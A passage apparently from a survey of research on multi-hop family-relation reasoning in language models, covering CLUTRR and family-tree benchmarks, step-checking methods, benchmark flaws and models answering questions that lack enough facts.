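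By contrast, *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tested small transformers that repeat the same layers without writing anything. The task used chains of parent and child links, mixed so that a model couldn't get the answer by counting words. Accuracy fell as the chains got longer, and extra repetitions helped only up to a point. Kimi and other large models showed a similar decline in *ImplicitHop*, where they had to answer directly.

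Written reasoning had clear limits in early 2025. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on finding relations in family trees. On trees of 10 or 20 people, it reached F1 scores of about 0.9 for grandsons and aunts but only slightly above 0.3 for paternal great-aunts. On trees of 40 people, it scored zero on all three relations, as did GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

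Models have improved a great deal since then. In the comparison in *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), frontier reasoning models do better on CLUTRR than any other system without hand-written rules. The paper's own system is an open language model with 7 billion parameters and an added component that combines relations. When the component receives the family graph, it answers every story with five to ten facts correctly. It does less well when the language model first has to extract the relations from the story, so interpreting the text is still harder than combining the relations, as Sinha and colleagues found in 2019.

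Another approach is to check the written steps. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) learns rules about family relations from a model's own reasoning, then uses them to find and repair bad steps. *Attention at Absolute Zero* gives results for what appears to be the same method on stories with eight to ten facts. The method was right on 62% of them with a 4-billion-parameter model and 75% with GPT-5.4.

Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. One of CLUTRR's rules treats any grandparent of a person's child as that person's parent, but in a real family the grandparent could also be a parent-in-law. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) therefore selected 330 two-fact questions whose answers hold in any real family. Gemma-3-27B, an open model, answered all of them correctly from both the full story and a shortened version.

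The same study also tested the models on inputs that no longer contained enough facts to settle the answer. The three largest models declined to answer, but Llama-3.1-8B and EXAONE-3.5-7.8B still answered 68% and 64% of these questions. Similarly, RoBERTa had sometimes kept answering "true" after Clark and colleagues deleted a necessary sentence.
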